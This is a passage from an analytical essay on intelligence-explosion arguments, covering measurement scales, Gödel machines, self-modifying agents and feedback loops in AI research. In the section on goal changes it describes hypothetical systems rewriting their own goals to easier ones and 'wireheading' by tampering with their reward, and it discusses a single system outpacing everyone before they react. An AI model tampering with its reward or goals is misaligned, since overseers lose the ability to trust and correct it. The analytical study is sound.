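Rescaling can also turn a series that levels off into one that keeps growing. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on never reaches 2. Subtracting each number from 2 and taking the reciprocal gives 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on. McDermott's objection about ever smaller increases, and Chalmers's answer to it, apply only to the original numbers.

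Benthall criticises Bostrom for giving no units of intelligence, and infers from nearly linear growth that there would be no intelligence explosion. But he also leaves the units unspecified, which matters because growth that is linear on scale B is exponential on scale A.

### Chess ratings and AI scores

All three columns have a counterpart in chess. In the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests, every player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 8 wins eight games against a player of strength 1 for every game lost. Ord points out that an Elo rating, the usual measure of chess skill, is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen to match an older rating system. With the usual constants, doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points.

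A chess program that gains 120 Elo points a year makes linear progress in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, roughly doubling each year. If the two start out equal, the program's share of wins, leaving draws aside, rises more and more slowly, from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. Ord objects to papers that contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, because the contrast may only reflect the habit of reporting chess skill on a logarithmic scale.

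Thorstad's claim about hardware raises the same problem. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper calls the growth of intelligence "sublinear in hardware growth". Hardware has grown 33-millionfold, or about 25 doublings. If each doubling had added 120 Elo points to the best chess program, its rating would have risen by only 3,000 points, but its strength would have risen 33-millionfold, in line with the hardware. If each doubling had added only 60 points, its strength would have risen less than 6,000-fold, which is sublinear on either scale. A straight line in Elo is therefore not enough to show that intelligence grew sublinearly. One also has to know how steep the line is and why Elo or strength is the right measure to compare with transistors.

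A second *Summary* of the paper, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Thorstad considers sublinear growth inconsistent with Bostrom's assumption that intelligence has doubled every 18 months. But both can be true, because a machine can double its A every 18 months while its B rises by a single point.

General scores for AI systems have the same ambiguity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single capability score to each model's results on many tests. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly in a straight line. The scores also predicted the models' time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time:

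time horizon = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58)

By this formula, a year's gain of 0.55 multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so the linear growth in scores corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so GPT-5 is about 1.7 times as capable by score and about 48 times as capable by predicted time horizon.

The 1.7 ratio between GPT-5's and GPT-4's scores has no meaning in any case, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, and Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande. If they added 10 to every model's score and every test's difficulty, their statistical model would fit the data just as well, but GPT-5 would score only 1.09 times as high as GPT-4.

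### What survives a change of scale

Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A and B are similar because a number's logarithm grows without bound whenever the number does. If A grows without bound before a certain date, B does so before the same date. Growth that is singular on one measure is therefore singular on both.

For example, let A start at 1 and grow at a yearly rate equal to its own square. It reaches 2 after 6 months, 4 after 9 months, 8 after 10.5 months and infinity after 12 months. At those times, B reaches 1, 2, 3 and infinity. B grows much more slowly than A but reaches infinity at the same time.

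Growth that is super-exponential on one scale need not be super-exponential on another. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on, which is super-exponential but not singular. The quantity's logarithm grows roughly with the square of time, so the logarithm's percentage growth rate falls every month. Two teams studying the same systems could therefore report opposite trends in the growth rate if one measured the quantity and the other its logarithm.

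The growth exponent p also changes. If A grows at a rate proportional to A^p, then A² grows at a rate proportional to (A²)^((p + 1)/2), so an exponent of 2 becomes 1.5 and an exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.1. Squaring A leaves the exponent on the same side of 1, but taking the logarithm of A turns an exponent of 1 into 0. Estimates of p based on different measures of ability are therefore not directly comparable.

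In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to remove the ambiguity by fixing one scale. They take a set of test tasks and divide a system's loss (a measure of its errors) on each by the lowest possible loss. Capability is zero on a chosen reference date and rises by 1 whenever the average of these ratios falls to about 37% of its earlier value. They propose estimating the growth exponent from past records and treating a value above 1 as a warning of runaway growth. They also claim that adding a constant to the scale does not change their qualitative results.

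That claim fails for the exponent. If a capability grows exponentially, its exponent is 1, and its rate of growth doubles as it rises from 1 to 2. Adding 9 to the scale turns this into a rise from 10 to 11. The rate of growth still doubles, but the capability gains only 10%, so the exponent is about 7. Subtracting 1 instead turns the next doubling, from 2 to 4, into a rise from 1 to 3, and the exponent is about 0.6. Since Anbar Jafari and colleagues put zero at the reference date, choosing another date could turn a warning into an all-clear.

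Their scale also has a ceiling. If losses on the reference date were twice the lowest possible value, capability can never exceed about 0.69, the level at which the system makes no avoidable errors. Capability therefore can't grow to infinity on this scale, although that is the main danger they want to test for. Its growth rate could still become infinite at a finite level, which they also count as a singularity. A fixed scale makes results easier to compare, but it needs a justification like any other scale.

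Ord's result about singular growth is more secure, but hard to use. Whether a quantity becomes infinite depends on how it would behave at every higher level, and faster growth over one range can make up for slower growth over another. Ord therefore concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the curve. People can measure growth over the past few years, but its shape depends on the scale. Generation time is an exception because it is measured in calendar time.

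A sudden change of pace is also easier to establish. If A starts to rise twice as fast overnight, B and C do too, because the systems just before and just after the change are at almost the same level, so a small gain on A converts to almost the same gain on B or C as it did before. Ho and colleagues designed their method partly to detect such rapid accelerations. A gradual acceleration over several years is harder to detect, because the conversion changes as the systems improve.

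Measures that are not similar can differ even in whether they reach a singularity. C is not similar to A, because C stays below 1 however large A becomes. Ord suggests that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of software, may not be similar to general ability either. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. With unlimited effective compute, a system might master all such tasks and still be mediocre at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

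### When infinity only means 100%

In 1916 the physicist Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole. It contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, called a coordinate singularity, came from his choice of coordinates and disappears in others. The description also contains an infinity at the centre, called an essential singularity, which remains in any coordinates.

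Ord applies this distinction to a standard measure in engineering, the mean time between failures. Suppose that a machine gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by 2.5 percentage points a year:

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92.5% | 13.3 |
| 2 | 95% | 20 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40 |
| 4 | 100% | Infinite |

The number of tasks per failure doubles in two years, doubles again in one, and becomes infinite in year 4, which is singular growth with p = 2. Over the same period, the share of tasks done correctly rises in a straight line to 100%. The infinity means only that the machine stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind. It is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when one measures the share of successes instead.

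A time horizon is similar to a mean time between failures. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work a task requires. The time horizon is then a half-life. A system with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of all two-hour tasks. If its horizon grows to 10 hours, it completes 93% of one-hour tasks. At 100 hours it completes 99.3%, and reaching 100% would take an infinite horizon.

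Those percentages depend on an assumption that Ord has since given up. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), he now thinks the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on. The paper argues that time-horizon data can't show this, because tasks also differ from one another. If a system fails early on the hard tasks, the tasks it is still working on later are mostly easy, so its failure rate appears to fall even if the rate is constant within each task. But on either view, a system that never fails has an infinite horizon.

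Ord therefore thinks that a time horizon could go to infinity without infinite intelligence. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the routine professional computer tasks in the test, whatever their length. It might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing. The point is theoretical, because METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, uses tasks of at most 16 hours and says that its current test can't estimate longer horizons. Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would shorten the improvement loop much, since it measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

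### Reasons to prefer one scale

"Twice as capable" has to be linked to something outside the test. In chess, that can be the odds of winning, but most work has no opponent. Even a chess player may care more about her chance of winning than about the odds, for example when she has to win one decisive game. Raising her odds from 10:1 to 100:1 raises her chance of winning only from 91% to 99%.

One could instead ask how many times more computing an older system would need to match the new one. This gives "100 times" a clear meaning, but the answer depends on which resource is counted, since a new system may need a tenth of the computing but just as much data. There is also no answer if no amount of the resource would let the older system match the new one.

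Economic value puts a number on anything people will pay for, but a system's price depends on its competitors. If another company gives away an equally good system, the price collapses even though the system's ability hasn't changed.

Research output is arguably the best scale for takeoff arguments, because the feedback loop depends on how much each system helps to build the next. One can score a system by the number of human researchers whose work it could do, so that twice the score means twice the labour. But that labour produces a better AI system, and how much better again depends on the scale. One can score the new system in researchers too. The claim "In a year, a system that does the work of 1,000 researchers can build one that does the work of 1,500" is definite and checkable. Such claims become meaningless once a system does work that no number of human researchers could do.

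The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be distorted by its focus on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. His answer helps us decide what to measure, but it doesn't help us choose between A, B and C, because all three can rank the systems by what we care about.

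*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend counting past infinity, instead of ordinary numbers. Each idealised agent's level depends on which ordinals it can recognise from their codes. An agent that knows certain things about another must have a higher level than that agent. A designer that knows those things about its own creation therefore can't have made something more intelligent than itself, and the paper presents this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Real designers may know much less about what they build, so the result may not apply to them.

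### Whether only the effects matter

The choice of scale doesn't change predictions of particular events. A new vaccine arrives on the same day however we score the machine that designed it. A correct curve on A also converts into a correct curve on B. One might conclude that the scale is harmless because only effects in the real world matter.

The choice of scale can mislead people who draw conclusions from the shape of the curve. Suppose C has risen from 0.80 to 0.89 and a certain job requires an A of 1,000. The systems still have to double their A seven times, but someone looking at C may think that AI has little room left to improve, because C only has to rise to 0.999. Conversely, someone who sees A grow exponentially may expect the world to change exponentially too, which doesn't follow if the effects depend on B.

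The effects don't determine which scale to use either, because the same gain can matter a great deal to one user and hardly at all to another. If a system's reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, a user who checks every step will barely notice. But for a user who needs 1,000 steps in a row without a mistake, the chance of success rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 37%.

Comparing dates avoids much of this trouble. Ord considers a case in which AI speeds up progress tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, so that each year brings what human researchers alone would have achieved in ten. If this is true on A, it is also true on B and C, because it depends on when each system arrives, not its score. He thinks such a speed-up could be dangerous even if growth never becomes singular. But measuring it requires estimating when people would have built the same systems without AI's help.

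## What is modified, and what counts as the "self"

In the growth equation, ability raises its own rate of growth. That could describe a program that edits its own code, or a laboratory where one AI system writes software that people use to train another. Writers call both self-improvement, but the two cases support different conclusions about takeoff.

### Four things a system can change

A present-day AI agent is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Ordinary source code trains and runs the model. Another layer of software, called the harness or scaffolding, gives the model its instructions, stores its notes and connects it to tools such as a web browser. In a textbook design, an agent's goals are a formula in the source code, whereas a language model's goals depend on both its weights and its instructions.

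Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort recent self-improving systems by the part that changes:

| Part | Systems | How the change works |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and context | Self-Refine, Reflexion | The model criticises its own answer in words and tries again |
| Memory and skills | SkillRL, AlphaApollo | The system collects reusable skills or tools |
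| Weights | GENOME | An evolutionary procedure alters a small set of weights |
| Harness code | STOP, Gödel Agent, Darwin Gödel Machine | The system rewrites the program that directs it |

New instructions take effect at once, while new weights may need months of training. But the gains from quick changes can soon stop. Zhang and colleagues report that Self-Refine stops improving after a few rounds, and that models without outside feedback often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

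*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* counts about 30 sublevels, from hardware to the master algorithm, and argues that returns diminish on each but that gains on different levels could multiply. A single 20% efficiency gain on each of 30 levels would make the whole system about 237 times as efficient. The gains multiply this way only if they are independent, as those from a faster chip and a more efficient algorithm usually are. Two methods of catching the same mistakes overlap, so their gains don't multiply.

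### Changing, improving, and improving at improvement

Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to evade antivirus programs but still do the same damage. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls this self-modification, the lowest of three levels. On the next level, self-improvement, software gets better at its task while its method of improvement stays the same, as in a genetic algorithm, which varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. On the highest level, recursive self-improvement, the system also improves its method of improvement, and may replace its algorithm with a completely different one several times. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015, and Zhang and colleagues think that no deployed system has convincingly reached this level since.

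Yampolskiy illustrates the difference between the two upper levels with a program that optimises other programs for speed and is run on its own source code. The first pass makes it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The faster version gets its results sooner, but it applies the same techniques as the original, so it has no new way to improve itself. Yampolskiy doesn't count buying more memory as recursive improvement either, though a system that invented a faster kind of memory would qualify.

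Yampolskiy adds that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns and make ever larger improvements. This makes an intelligence explosion part of the definition. But a system can get better at improving itself while its improvements shrink, because the remaining problems may get harder faster than its skill grows. A programmer who becomes twice as skilled will still fix fewer bugs each week if the remaining ones are three times as hard to fix. It is clearer to call such a process recursive and treat the size of its gains as a separate question. J. S. Hall similarly argues that if people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can presumably build another, but it doesn't follow that people or AI can improve themselves without limit.

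In his early work, Yudkowsky called a program designed to improve itself recursively a "seed AI". It would understand its own design well enough to change it, and each change would help it make the next. He contrasted this with human culture, where knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge but the brains that acquire it stay much the same. He expected human programmers to do most of the work until the seed AI was fairly intelligent, with its own contributions hardly mattering before then.

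Some arguments purport to show that no program can become more capable by changing its own code. In one that Yampolskiy sets out, a program can't solve a certain problem, so it changes its code and then solves it. But the change was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The argument uses "can" in two senses. Someone who can't read Russian today can learn it and read *War and Peace* in five years, but that doesn't mean she can read Russian now. The argument shows only that a program can't reach anything that was unreachable from its starting point, and what is reachable may include a great deal.

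A second argument concerns information. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that a program's Kolmogorov complexity can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds of self-improvement, because the original program and the number 1,000,000 are enough to describe the millionth version. This limits how much a sealed-off program can learn about the world. But the limit doesn't apply to a program that takes in data from outside, and even a short program can be extremely capable, as the rule for perfect chess shows.

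Self-modification also requires a way to decide what counts as an improvement. Yampolskiy asks how a system should compare two versions of itself when one is better at chess and the other at poker. A person can settle this by saying what the system is for, but a system deciding alone needs a goal and a way to tell whether a change serves it.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the strictest answer to that problem, since it makes no change to itself without a proof that the change is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. *Gödel Machines* and a shorter account in *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history, describe how it works:

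1. Its makers give the machine software for its task and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go. An example is the total reward it can expect in the future.
2. They add axioms that describe the hardware, the utility function, the whole of the original software, and whatever they know about the environment.
3. Part of the software is a proof searcher. It systematically tries out pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine and a candidate proof that running this program would raise expected utility.
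4. When it finds a pair with a valid proof, the machine runs the program. The rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine can rewrite itself only after proving that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, not just that the new version is better than the old one. Suppose a rewrite would gain 10% now but rule out a later one worth 50%. An ordinary optimiser takes the 10% and gets stuck. If the Gödel machine's axioms imply that the larger gain is worth waiting for, it cannot prove that rewriting now is better. This is why *Gödel Machines* calls every rewrite globally optimal.

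The guarantee is only as good as the axioms and the utility function, and it covers only rewrites that the machine can prove useful. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* claims that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. That is right if humans also insist on a proof from the same axioms. But in practice people adopt new software because it did well in tests, and many useful changes to AI systems have come about this way.

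The design of a Gödel machine doesn't determine how fast it improves. One machine might find a proof in the first hour that lets it double its speed, a second might find a single 1% improvement after a century, and a third might never find any. All three satisfy the definition and have the same guarantee. *Gödel Machines* calls the proof search optimally efficient in the usual mathematical sense, which ignores constant factors, so a search that takes a trillion times as long as another can still be of the same order. The machine can reduce such slowdowns by rewriting itself, if it can prove that doing so is useful.

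Logic adds further obstacles. Genewein and colleagues note that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself and is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that some truths have no proof within a given system. Yampolskiy points to Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that acts on proofs therefore has trouble establishing that a replacement that also acts on proofs would be reliable. Yampolskiy also mentions a procrastination paradox: if making a change tomorrow is as good as making it today, the machine may put it off for ever.

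An optimal rewrite may remove the proof searcher. If the machine has an hour left to earn reward, it may do best to delete the searcher and spend all its computing power on the task. That rewrite would be the best one available, but it would also end the machine's self-improvement, so optimal self-modification need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

### When a system would change its goals

A Gödel machine judges every rewrite by its utility function, but a system with full access to its own code could rewrite that function too. Suppose a machine's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and it considers replacing that goal with having at least one. If it judges the change by its present goal, as Häggström assumes, it rejects the change. If it instead judges the change by how fully it will satisfy whatever goal it has afterwards, it accepts, because a single paperclip would then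 satisfy its goal completely. If it doesn't foresee that a new goal would change its behaviour, it has no reason to avoid the change and may end up with the new goal.

Yampolskiy reports a related result by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the "Simpleton Gambit", in which an agent chooses to modify itself to its own detriment because someone offers it a high enough reward. He himself argues that sufficiently capable self-improving machines will "wirehead", meaning they will tamper with whatever produces their reward instead of earning it.

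Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power depends on the agent's own preferences, so an agent can change its score by changing those preferences. The paperclip machine with the easier goal succeeds completely without having become better at anything. Anyone who claims that a self-modifying system's success at its goals will explode therefore has to hold the goals fixed.

Goals also affect whether the loop runs. A machine that expects its successor to have different goals has a reason not to build it, so Chalmers's sequence could stop even though every machine in it is able to continue. Yampolskiy asks whether parts of the code, such as the encoded goals and the module that checks changes, should stay the same from one generation to the next, like stretches of DNA that many related species share. This is conceivable for a program with a separate goal module, but a language model has no such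 module, and training that makes it a better programmer may also change its goals.

### From proofs to tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes part of its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests changes instead of proving that they help. It maintains an archive of AI agents that rewrite their own harness code, and it uses external benchmarks to measure whether each new version works better. The language model inside the agents stays fixed, as do the benchmarks and success criteria, which people chose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the most sophisticated systems of this kind depend on external tests to keep making progress.

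Testing is far more practical than proving, but a test measures how well an agent does its tasks, not how well it improves itself. Suppose one agent solves 40% of the tasks and its descendants never get past 42%, while another solves 35% and has descendants that reach 50%. The second agent is the better ancestor, but a system that always builds on the current top scorer will choose the first. A successor called the Huxley Gödel Machine is meant to correct for this by estimating the long-term fitness of whole lineages. That estimate comes closer than a task score to measuring what separates Yampolskiy's two upper levels.

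According to Zhang and colleagues, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, replaces the fixed test with evaluators that evolve along with its agents, within limited periods meant to keep the target from moving too erratically. This could help when agents have learned everything the old test rewards. But if the evaluators change too, a rising score no longer shows by itself that the agents have improved, so someone has to compare old and new agents on the same tasks.

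Zhang and colleagues think the deeper obstacle is a lack of introspection. They start from John von Neumann's idea of a critical level of complexity, below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build machines at least as complex as themselves. By analogy, they suggest that a system may need access to an adequate description of itself, and the means to simulate and modify what the description covers, before it can keep improving on its own. They think current language models have only fragments of this ability. Yampolskiy raises the same worry, using the example of a squirrel, which lacks the mental capacity to understand how a squirrel's brain works. He adds that a system may become harder to understand as it becomes more intelligent.

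Both points apply mainly to a program that has to improve itself alone. Evolution involves no understanding, yet it produced human brains, and the engineers who turned GPT-4 into GPT-5 did not fully understand how either model works. They had many ideas, a lot of computing power and ways to test the results. A system that includes all these things can improve even if no part of it understands the whole.

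### A larger self

If a program replaces most of its source code in every generation, it isn't clear what remains of the "self". Yampolskiy notices this and suggests reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement", in which a system creates a different system that is better at the same goals. He also describes an indirect kind, in which people and AI systems improve AI together. But he doesn't think today's research really counts as self-improvement, because the scientists stay as they are.

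Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by using "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean only that the process of improvement refers back to itself. They describe three ways this can happen, each with a counterpart in human history. The first is through better code, algorithms and chip designs, which correspond to genetic evolution. The second is through data that saves later effort, such as papers, proofs, software tools and training examples, which corresponds to culture. The third is through division of labour, which can become recursive if specialised agents free up resources that go into still larger and more specialised groups. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much the third matters for AI, because groups of agents today gain mostly from working in parallel.

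On this reading, no program has to modify itself. A company can use one AI system to build the next, then retire the old one without ever having changed its code. One can call this recursive technology improvement, to distinguish it from an agent that improves itself. The technology improves through a process that includes people, organisations and machines.

Burtsev (2026) models this larger self in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. The system that improves is an "AI–R&D system", which can include human researchers, laboratories, computers and the procedures for testing new models. Its operational closure is the fraction of the possible gain from better AI research that gets through the whole development process and makes the successor more capable. For example, if an AI proposes a hundred good changes but the laboratory has time to test only ten, most of the gain is lost.

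Operational closure is different from autonomy. A laboratory where people review every change can have high closure if they review quickly and well. An AI that works unsupervised has low closure if its ideas fail in testing or never make it into the next model. Closure also doesn't mean isolation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a sealed-off loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns to noise. He argues that recursive improvement needs varied input, which many copies of the same model don't provide.

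Closure can determine whether gains grow or fade from one cycle to the next. Suppose a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity by 3% if all of it got through, but also uses up easy ideas and makes further progress 2% harder. With a closure of 50%, the benefit is only 1.5%, so the effect fades. If the laboratory raises closure to 80% by testing ideas faster, the benefit is 2.4% and the effect grows, although the AI is no more intelligent than before. Burtsev calls the ratio of benefit to added difficulty the recursive reproduction number, after the number used to predict whether an epidemic will spread. In his model, spending more on research speeds up progress without necessarily changing this ratio, so the speed of progress alone doesn't prove whether the loop amplifies itself.

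The self can be larger than one organisation. For example, two laboratories might each get back 0.6 of any gain through their own research and another 0.5 from what the other publishes. Each laboratory's gains would shrink if it worked alone, but together they get back 1.1, so their gains grow and the self that improves is the pair. Burtsev stresses that his numbers are illustrative, because nobody has yet measured closure or the other quantities directly. Still, the model shows that examining a single AI system, or even a single company, isn't enough to tell whether improvement is self-sustaining.

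### Three feedback loops

Computers need chips, and chips need factories, so the boundary can be wider still. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops by what AI improves:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 times |
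| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10^5 times |

The production figure in the last column assumes energy captured on Earth. Forethought would add another factor of 10^9 if people could capture all of the sun's energy. The probabilities are rough judgements that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

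Each loop requires AI to take over a different kind of work. AI companies generate the data they need to automate software research, and they can test most ideas on their own computers. Chip designers depend on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Building factories also requires robots that can do a very wide range of manual work. Forethought therefore expects AI to automate software first and production last.

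The slowest loop is the one most likely to accelerate eventually. If robots can build all the machines and buildings they need, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, and better designs speed this up further. For software progress to accelerate, each doubling of research effort has to yield more than one doubling of efficiency, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Even if software improvements run out, a slower explosion that includes chips and factories could still happen. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops.

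### Five cases

These definitions agree less often than one might expect:

| Case | Does a program modify itself? | Recursive in Yampolskiy's sense? | Recursive in the structural sense? | Forethought's loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler compiles itself | Yes | No | No, since it involves no AI | None |
| An agent rewrites its harness | Yes | Only if it gets better at rewriting | Yes | Software |
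| An AI designs better chips | No | Possibly | Yes | Chip technology |
| A model makes training data for its successor | No | Only if the successor makes better data | Yes | Software |
| AI writes most of a laboratory's code under human direction | No | Indirectly at best | Yes, in a weak form | Software |

A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. A compiler that compiles itself is the purest case of self-modification in the table, but also the least explosive, because it stops improving after a few passes. So we can't infer anything about takeoff from the fact that a program has changed its own code.

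An agent that rewrites its harness can go further, since it might add a tool that helps it find the next improvement, such as a program that searches its old experiments for overlooked ideas. But as long as the model inside stays fixed, the agent can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers dispute how much of the progress in such systems comes from new strategies and how much from drawing out existing abilities.

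An AI that designs chips does not modify itself, but its work may speed up every later AI system. Genewein and colleagues include chip designs even in the narrowest conception of recursive improvement. The process is recursive if the chips go into the data centre that trains the AI's successor and the successor then designs better chips, but not if they go into games consoles. Even when it is recursive, each round has to wait for the new chips to be manufactured.

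Whether a model's output is useful for training later models depends on how reliably it can be checked. When a program like AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, the rules of the game determine who has won, so each generation has reliable lessons for the next. Text has no equivalent rules. Zhang and colleagues describe "model collapse", in which models that learn from earlier models' output gradually lose the variety of the original human writing. Companies can avoid this where they have a way to tell good data from bad. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that an employee of a leading AI company said at a workshop in July 2025 that he had used AI tools to produce about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. The paper doesn't say how much better the future models became as a result, which one would need to know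 to judge the strength of the feedback loop.

In 2026, people disagree about whether a laboratory where AI writes most of the code is an example of recursive self-improvement. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) found that some leading companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to better models, while others reserve it for AI that works towards better models fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants saw this use of AI as the beginnings of Good's loop, while others saw it as ordinary automation, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

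The sceptics have a point about the word. If every tool that helps to build its own replacement counts, recursive self-improvement began long before AI, since engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. Computing advanced quickly during that time, but progress didn't explode. A company that uses the term in this broad sense can't claim the consequences that Good and Yudkowsky attributed to the narrow one.

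The laboratory's loop may still be dangerous. A programming language doesn't improve itself when people use it to build better computers, but an AI system that writes code may soon also choose experiments and interpret their results. The danger depends on how much of the work the system can take over, and Salvaggio thinks the limits are severe. He cites a study in which AI agents tried to answer research questions from unpublished papers. They built the software for their experiments but did poorly at choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach had failed. In the laboratory, people do those parts of the work, so progress can continue, but only as fast as they can work.

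### A sudden lead, or faster progress everywhere

In one familiar scenario, a single system improves so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind before they can react. This requires every step of the improvement loop to be fast. If a program can change its harness and test the result in an hour, it could make 49 gains of 10%, which compound to a hundredfold improvement, in about two days. If every round needs a three-month training run, only four rounds fit in a year, and each must more than triple the system's ability to produce the same result. Waiting for human reviewers or chip factories slows the process in the same way. A system could therefore open up a lead within days only if it autonomously kept finding large improvements in the parts of itself that it can change quickly. So far, systems that improve themselves this way have levelled off.

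AI progress in general can speed up without any single program understanding itself, modifying itself or working unsupervised, as long as better AI makes AI development as a whole more productive. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three organisations that share their advances go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, although none of them could sustain the loop alone. In another, three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, even though one of them starts with a much stronger internal loop and all of them put in more effort. These times depend on invented parameters, so only the comparison matters. In the simulations, sharing made overall progress faster and spread each organisation's improvements to the others.

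A private loop that includes people lies between these two outcomes. A company could use its best models internally, keep its discoveries secret and pull ahead over months or years, with human researchers involved at every step. Forethought expects power to be most concentrated if software alone drives the explosion, because whoever owns the chips and algorithms then needs nobody else. If better chips are necessary, the suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence. If the loop extends to factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, gain influence too. A company's lead would also depend on how well it keeps its secrets, since a rival that copies the latest model gets the benefit of every earlier round.

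## Efficiency and research labour in place of intelligence

A laboratory can count how many copies of an AI system its chips can run, though it may struggle to say how intelligent the system is. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many copies, the laboratory has, in a clear sense, twice as much AI labour. Many recent takeoff models therefore let A in the growth equation stand for software efficiency, which Ord notes sidesteps the problem of measuring intelligence.

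Past gains in efficiency can also be measured. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), draw on OpenAI's finding that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Burtsev similarly defines capability in his model as the average fall in the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks equally well.

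### How efficiency feeds back into research

Several of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce new ideas:

dA/dt = q × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, which here means software efficiency.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- q is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and sets how much extra researchers add. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.68 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
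- β (beta) is above 0 and sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve by about 29%.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β. That is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially too. AI gives research labour another way to grow:

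1. Assume that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed amount of computing power C. The amount of labour is then L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers.
2. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = q × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β).
3. Since q × C^λ doesn't change, we can call it k. The equation becomes dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β).

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when the labour added by each gain outweighs the added difficulty of the next one. More computing power would raise k but not p, so it would speed up growth without changing its type.

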